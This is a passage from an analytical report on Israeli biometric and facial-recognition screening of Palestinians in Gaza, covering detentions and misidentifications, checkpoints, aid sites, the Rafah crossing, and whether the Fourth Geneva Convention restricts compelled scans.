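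It is also unclear whether the questioning led to his release. Maram had used his phone to alert friends abroad, The New Yorker and other publications were demanding his release, and the writers' association PEN International had issued a public appeal. Abu Toha credits the campaign. Captain T. had told him to expect several days, but the military released him the next day. Either explanation fits that timing, so his case is not evidence of how well the review works for a detainee who is unknown abroad.

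Others were held much longer. Muhammad al-Kurdi, an ambulance driver whom soldiers captured at a checkpoint south of Gaza City that November, said they held him for 32 days. Ahmad Muhammad, a barber from Khan Younis, told +972 Magazine that a soldier called him out of a convoy by his blue shirt in January 2024 and that he spent a year in prison without learning why. Neither man's account mentions a face scan, but both men would have depended on the same kind of review. At Sde Teiman, a detainee could be held for up to 75 days without a judge's approval. Officers there said that 35 detainees had died at the base or in nearby hospitals. They attributed some of the deaths to earlier wounds or illness and denied that any resulted from abuse.

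Detainees may not be released even after a human finds the mistake. Soldiers arrested Abeer Ghaban at a Gaza checkpoint in December 2023. She told +972 Magazine that the army had confused her husband, a farmer, with a Hamas member who had exactly the same name, and that a soldier admitted this after comparing photographs. She spent another six weeks in prison while her three children, the oldest aged ten, fended for themselves.

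The military also has to correct the watch list, or the next camera will recognise the same person and flag him again. It has not said whether it removed Abu Toha's name after releasing him.

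## Where has biometric screening been reported since, and is it lawful?

Since the first scans on the Salah al-Din corridor, biometric screening has been reported at the Netzarim corridor, in north Gaza, at food distribution sites and at the Rafah crossing to Egypt. The evidence is strongest for Rafah, because several Israeli outlets described the system there as the crossing opened. For the other places, the evidence comes mostly from people who saw a camera but not the software it used.

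### Netzarim and north Gaza in 2024

The Netzarim corridor is a 6.5-kilometre military road that cuts Gaza in two, with wide strips of cleared land on both sides. *A Cartography of Genocide* (2024), a mapping project by the London research group Forensic Architecture, locates two permanent checkpoints where the corridor meets Gaza's main north–south roads, Salah al-Din and al-Rashid, and four temporary ones elsewhere in Gaza. Civilians could pass only from north to south.

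Forensic Architecture's summary of its findings mentions surveillance at the checkpoints but doesn't name a technology. The claim about biometrics comes from Emelie Andersin, who writes for the Lieber Institute that the group identified remotely controlled biometric cameras at both the permanent and temporary checkpoints, reportedly connected to a large database of photographs and biometric data. A map can establish where a checkpoint stood but not what software processed the pictures. The South African government also paid Forensic Architecture for a report to use in its genocide case against Israel. This is a reason to treat the group's interpretations with care, though anyone with satellite images can check where the checkpoints were.

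The witness accounts from north Gaza are more detailed. In October 2024 the Israeli military began an offensive there and ordered people out of the Jabalia refugee camp. Three of them described face scans to Hajjaj, the Gaza correspondent of the news site Mondoweiss:

- Ishaaq al-Daour was sheltering in a school with more than 700 people when soldiers stormed it on 20 October. He said they made the men go down into a ditch, then climb out one at a time and stand in front of a camera for at least three minutes. Soldiers then told each man his name, age, work, relatives and address.
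- Hiba al-Fram described a scan of the face and retina. Soldiers led women to the camera five at a time, she said, and arrested two of them because of the scan.
- Abdul Karim al-Zuwaidi, a journalist, said soldiers read personal details aloud from their screens and took away dozens of young men. He did not see the screens himself.

Mondoweiss could not verify what the cameras were. The accounts agree on the main points but don't rule out other explanations. Al-Fram said everyone in her queue was holding up an identity card, so the soldiers could have got the names from the cards and looked up the rest. Three minutes is also far longer than a face search needs, so the soldiers may have spent the time reading a file or taking several pictures of each person to store. A retinal scan requires the eye to be very close to the device, so if a machine did examine al-Fram's eyes at a distance, it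 probably recorded the iris.

### The food sites of 2025

In May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), an American organisation backed by Israel, began handing out food at sites in zones under Israeli military control. It contracted a logistics company, Safe Reach Solutions (SRS), to run the sites and another firm, UG Solutions, to hire armed guards. That July two UG Solutions contractors spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for its article *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo*. The article is mostly about shooting, but the two men also described surveillance.

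Both said that cameras monitored the distributions at every site, and that American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched the footage live in the same control room, a shipping container on the Israeli side of the Kerem Shalom crossing. The contractor who had supplied the news agency with videos also said that some of the cameras had facial recognition software, and that when they filmed a person of interest already in the system, the person's name and age appeared on the screen. The Israeli soldiers took notes and compared the analysts' information with their own drone footage. The contractor didn't know where the system's data came from.

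He also said SRS had told staff to photograph anyone who looked "out of place", without defining the term, and that the pictures went into the facial recognition database.

The Associated Press could not independently verify the contractor's account of the system, and journalists had no access to the sites. AP reporters did see live shots of the sites in which some video streams were labeled "analytics", and the contractor said these were the ones with facial recognition. The reporters also saw an internal SRS report from June. According to the report, the company's intelligence team would circulate a "POI Mugs Card" to staff, with photographs taken at the sites of Palestinians it considered persons of interest.

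The label "video analytics" is weak evidence of face-search software, because the term also covers software that counts people or detects movement. The card shows that SRS collected and shared pictures of particular Palestinians, but staff can do that without face-search software.

SRS said that it had never used biometrics, which contradicts the contractor's account, and no published document settles who is right. It also said that accusations of intelligence gathering were false, which is hard to reconcile with an intelligence team that circulated photographs of suspects. SRS said that it coordinated movements with the Israeli authorities, as every aid group in Gaza must. An unnamed Israeli security official said there were no security screening systems "developed or operated by the army within the aid sites". That would be true even if the contractor was right, since an American company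 could have run the software and the control room was outside the sites.

In Associated Press' *Organization denies AP report*, GHF called the main witness a disgruntled former contractor whom his employer had dismissed for misconduct, and said the story's claims were false. Its reply dealt with the shooting and did not mention facial recognition. The claim about names on the screen rests on the witness's word alone, so a grudge would be a reason to doubt it, but not the internal report. GHF closed in November 2025, after the ceasefire.

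### Rafah since February 2026

Israel reopened the Rafah crossing to people on foot on 2 February 2026, under the ceasefire of October 2025. The crossing had been almost entirely closed since Israeli forces seized it in May 2024. About 150 people were initially to leave each day and 50 to return, according to Ynet's *Rebuilt but not manned* (2026). Palestinian Authority staff run the terminal, and a European Union mission monitors it. Egypt sends Israel the names of the next day's travellers, and Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, decides who may cross.

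Israeli outlets largely agree on how people leaving Gaza are screened. According to JNS's *Israel to reopen Rafah Crossing under ceasefire framework*, Israeli officers in a remote control room use facial recognition to verify that travellers are on pre-approved lists. The news agency TPS-IL adds that the officers open or block a turnstile electronically. Both say or imply that no Israelis work at the terminal. DW's *Gaza* (2026) instead reports that Israeli personnel are stationed on the Palestinian side and carry out the security checks, perhaps because it counts the checkpoint further inside Gaza as part of the crossing.

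That checkpoint, Regavim, is for people coming back. The military's own description, in Israel National News' *IDF inspection facility near Rafah Crossing*, has security forces verifying identities against approved lists and searching luggage, which they could do with a passport alone. Other outlets report more than that, and disagree about what the forces scan:

| Source | Checks on people returning through Regavim |
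|---|---|
| All Israel News | Facial recognition and a physical security check |
| bne IntelliNews | "Biometric identification", facial recognition and body searches |
| Sherman | Iris scans and fingerprints |

The second row comes from bne IntelliNews' *Israel reopens Rafah Crossing for civilian movement* (2026) and the third from Sherman's column *The problematic reopening of the Rafah border crossing* (2026). All three accounts could be true if the checkpoint takes several measurements. But they date from around the opening, and none includes a traveller's description of being scanned. Facial recognition has the most support, while only Sherman mentions irises and fingerprints.

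### How an approved list differs from a watch list

At a checkpoint with a watch list, the system lets everyone through except the people it recognises. At the Rafah turnstile, as JNS and TPS-IL describe it, the system stops everyone except the people it recognises. The same mistakes therefore have opposite effects:

| What goes wrong | Watch list in a crowd | Approved list at a gate |
|---|---|---|
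| The software takes one person for another | Soldiers may detain a stranger | The gate may open for someone without approval |
| The software fails to recognise a listed person | A wanted person walks on | An approved traveller has to stay behind |
| The list itself is wrong | Soldiers stop someone who should not be on it | Officers refuse someone who should be on it |

An army that mainly fears letting a militant through would therefore set a low match threshold for the crowd and a high one for the gate.

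False matches are also much rarer at the gate, because the list is short. The invented rate of one false match in a million comparisons produced about ten wrong alerts a day in a crowd of 10,000. At the same rate, if the software compares someone without approval with the 150 people due to leave that day, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 6,700. With one-to-one verification against the passport, it is one in a million. Failed recognition would be more common. If the software recognises 98% of approved travellers, it would miss three of the 150 each day, and they would be turned away unless somebody checked their papers.

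This applies only if the software searches nothing but the approved list. Sherman writes that it compares travellers with "an internal security database", which sounds more like a watch list. The military could be checking the same picture against both.

In either case, the Shin Bet decides whom to put on the list before travellers arrive. Anyone not on it can't leave Gaza, however accurate the facial recognition is.

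### Where screening stands in late 2026

Israel closed the Rafah crossing on 28 February, when war with Iran broke out, and announced in March that it would reopen. COGAT, the Israeli defence body that handles civilian affairs in Gaza, said the crossing would operate as before, with further identification and screening at Regavim (Daily Sabah, *Israel to partially reopen Gaza’s Rafah crossing closed during Iran war*, 2026).

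At the end of June, the checks on returning travellers moved from Regavim to Kerem Shalom. Anadolu's *İsrail, ağır kısıtlamaların ardından Gazze'ye dönüşlerde arama noktasını Kerem Ebu Salim'e taşıdı* (2026) cites a report by the broadcaster KAN in which Israeli security sources attributed the move to smuggling attempts. Israel said the crossing mechanism would stay the same, which suggests that any biometric checks at Regavim also moved to Kerem Shalom.

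Travellers' accounts don't confirm this. People who passed through the new site told Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, about long walks with their luggage, electronic bag scanners and surveillance cameras all over the site. Others told The New Arab that soldiers threw their clothes onto the sand and confiscated phones and watches. None of them mentioned a face, iris or fingerprint scan. A camera could have scanned their faces unnoticed, but people generally notice when a soldier takes their fingerprints. The lack of any mention is therefore some evidence against Sherman's version, at least for the new site.

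On 3 November Israel turned travellers back at Rafah without notice. Xinhua reported that Israeli radio had cited military sources who blamed smuggling and interference by Hamas's security services. The crossing was working again by 26 November, when 53 people left and 53 returned, according to Safa's *مغادرة 53 مريضًا ومرافقًا وعودة 53 مسافرًا عبر معبر رفح اليوم* (2026). Over the month 1,383 people left Gaza and 721 came back, Safa reports, citing Gaza's crossings authority. That is about 70 a day in both directions combined, roughly a third of the number planned in February.

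The evidence for biometric checks elsewhere under the ceasefire is thin. The "yellow line" separates the part of Gaza that the Israeli military controls from the rest. Sherman calls the checks at Regavim the "Yellow Line protocol", but describes only checks on people coming from Egypt, not on those crossing the line.

There are also plans to house Palestinians near Rafah. In January, Amir Avivi, a retired Israeli general who heads a private security forum, told Reuters about a camp for hundreds of thousands of people where soldiers would use facial recognition to control entry and exit, according to UNN's *Israel plans to build a large camp in Rafah*. The camp had not yet been built. *Trump's Board of Peace approves pilot project to house Gazans* (Hendawi, 2026) reports that in July the Board of Peace, which President Trump set up to oversee Gaza, approved a smaller pilot with portable cabins.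 A board official spoke of "vetted" civilians in CNA's *Trump's Board of Peace planning pilot 'humanitarian zone' in south Gaza* (2026), but officials can vet people by name, so the word isn't evidence of biometrics.

### Does the Fourth Geneva Convention forbid compelled scans?

No treaty on the law of war expressly bans scanning faces. Andersin cites Alison Mitchell, who argues that the law of war does not seem to prohibit facial recognition directly. Andersin also cites Marten Zwanenburg and Emily Crawford, who argue that particular rules may restrict or even forbid taking biometrics from certain categories of protected people. Andersin herself relies on two articles of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in the hands of an enemy power.

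Article 31 forbids "physical or moral coercion" against protected people, "in particular to obtain information from them or from third parties". Andersin argues that if biometric data counts as information, forcing Palestinians to undergo a face scan may be prohibited coercion. Article 27 entitles protected people to respect for their persons and their honour, which she suggests could include a degree of data protection. She cites the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose 2020 commentary on a similar rule for prisoners of war acknowledges that new surveillance technology can affect their right to such respect.

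A face does not fit easily under the term "information". Coercing someone for information usually means making them tell what they know, but a face is visible to any soldier at any checkpoint, and the names and relatives that appear on the screen come from the army's own files. However, a face template lets the army connect a stranger in a crowd with those files, which the person may have very good reason to avoid.

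Andersin's argument may not depend on this point. The words "in particular" make obtaining information only one example of the coercion Article 31 bans, so coercion for another purpose can breach it too. But on that reading, the ban would forbid soldiers from making anyone stop at a checkpoint, unless other parts of the Convention allow it.

Article 27 itself also lets the parties take "measures of control and security" that are necessary as a result of the war. The ICRC's older commentary on the Convention gives examples ranging from requiring people to carry identity cards to interning them. If an army may do these things, it is difficult to argue that it may never photograph a face. The Convention still requires the measure to be necessary and the treatment humane. There is a strong case that searching for hostages, or for men filmed during the 7 October attack, is necessary. The case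 is much weaker for storing the faces of everyone who walks past, or for keeping a list that includes people like Abu Toha because a single prisoner named them.

Andersin cites reports that soldiers used gunfire to make people move through the checkpoints, and the ICRC's view that coercion under Article 31 includes pressure "direct or indirect, obvious or hidden". The scan seems coercive for anyone who had no other way south, even if, as a defender of the military could argue, it was incidental to forcing people to move. Al-Zuwaidi said that people from Jabalia tried to avoid the checkpoints but could not.

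The Convention allows some coercion in a lawful evacuation, but Andersin writes that the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and UN experts considered the evacuation order of 13 October 2023 unlawful. Even if the order was lawful, the exception covers only measures needed to carry out the evacuation, and people can move south without a face scan.

Her argument is weaker where the scanning was secret. Someone who doesn't know about a camera hasn't been pressured into facing it, even if soldiers forced him onto the road. The duty of respect in Article 27 fits hidden cameras better, but it is vaguer, since the Convention doesn't define respect for a person and it is unsettled whether the duty extends to data.

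The questioning is the clearest breach of Article 31 in the witnesses' accounts. Al-Daour and al-Fram both said that soldiers demanded information about relatives and neighbours and threatened to kill them if they lied. If true, this was coercion to obtain information, whether or not the soldiers used a camera.

Screening at Rafah is easier to defend, since states routinely check identities at borders and a short approved list is a narrow measure. But security needs can't justify the mistreatment that returnees described around the check. The United Nations' *Patterns of ill-treatment and coercion reported among Palestinians returning to Gaza* (2026) records their accounts of armed Palestinians, allegedly backed by the Israeli military, who escorted them to the checkpoint and in some cases handcuffed, blindfolded, threatened and robbed them.

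### Consent when food depends on it

The legal dispute at the food sites is about whether people who need to eat can consent to giving up their data. In August 2025 GHF began a trial in which Palestinians could reserve a food package online through an account linked to personal information and photo identification. GHF presented this as help for people who lose out when food goes to whoever arrives first. Southey argues in *The Cost of Aid* that the trial created two classes of people, because those who gave their data could secure food while those who refused risked going without. On this view, people facing hunger had little real choice about giving their data.

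Southey accepts that aid groups have long collected data to manage queues and prevent people from collecting aid twice. Southey objects when the data serves a security purpose, and proposes three tests: whether the operator checks people against watch lists, whether armed forces can see the data, and whether the data affects who is detained or attacked. If the contractor's account is right, the food sites fail at least the first two.

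The law of war requires the parties to let impartial relief through and forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare. Southey argues that a scan which predictably keeps people away from food could breach those rules, and that the operator should have to show why a less intrusive check would not do. This argument is stronger than one based on consent alone, because it doesn't depend on whether a hungry person's agreement is valid. But it needs evidence that people stayed away because of the cameras, and Southey offers none. It also applies only to scans that people knew about, and if the cameras identified them secretly, as the contractor's account suggests, nobody had asked for their consent.

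Parts of the factual case in Southey's essay are weakly supported. The essay states that the Israeli military has acknowledged using Corsight and Google Photos, but only anonymous officers have done so. Its claim that scans at the food sites may have been mandatory relies on other people's reports, and SRS denies using biometrics.

If the reports are accurate, responsibility may extend beyond Israel. Southey argues that a state that funds an aid operation could share responsibility if it contributes materially to unlawful detention or targeting and knows that the operation's data is used for it. The United States had pledged $30 million to GHF by the time the contractors spoke, but nobody has shown that American officials knew of any face search at the sites.
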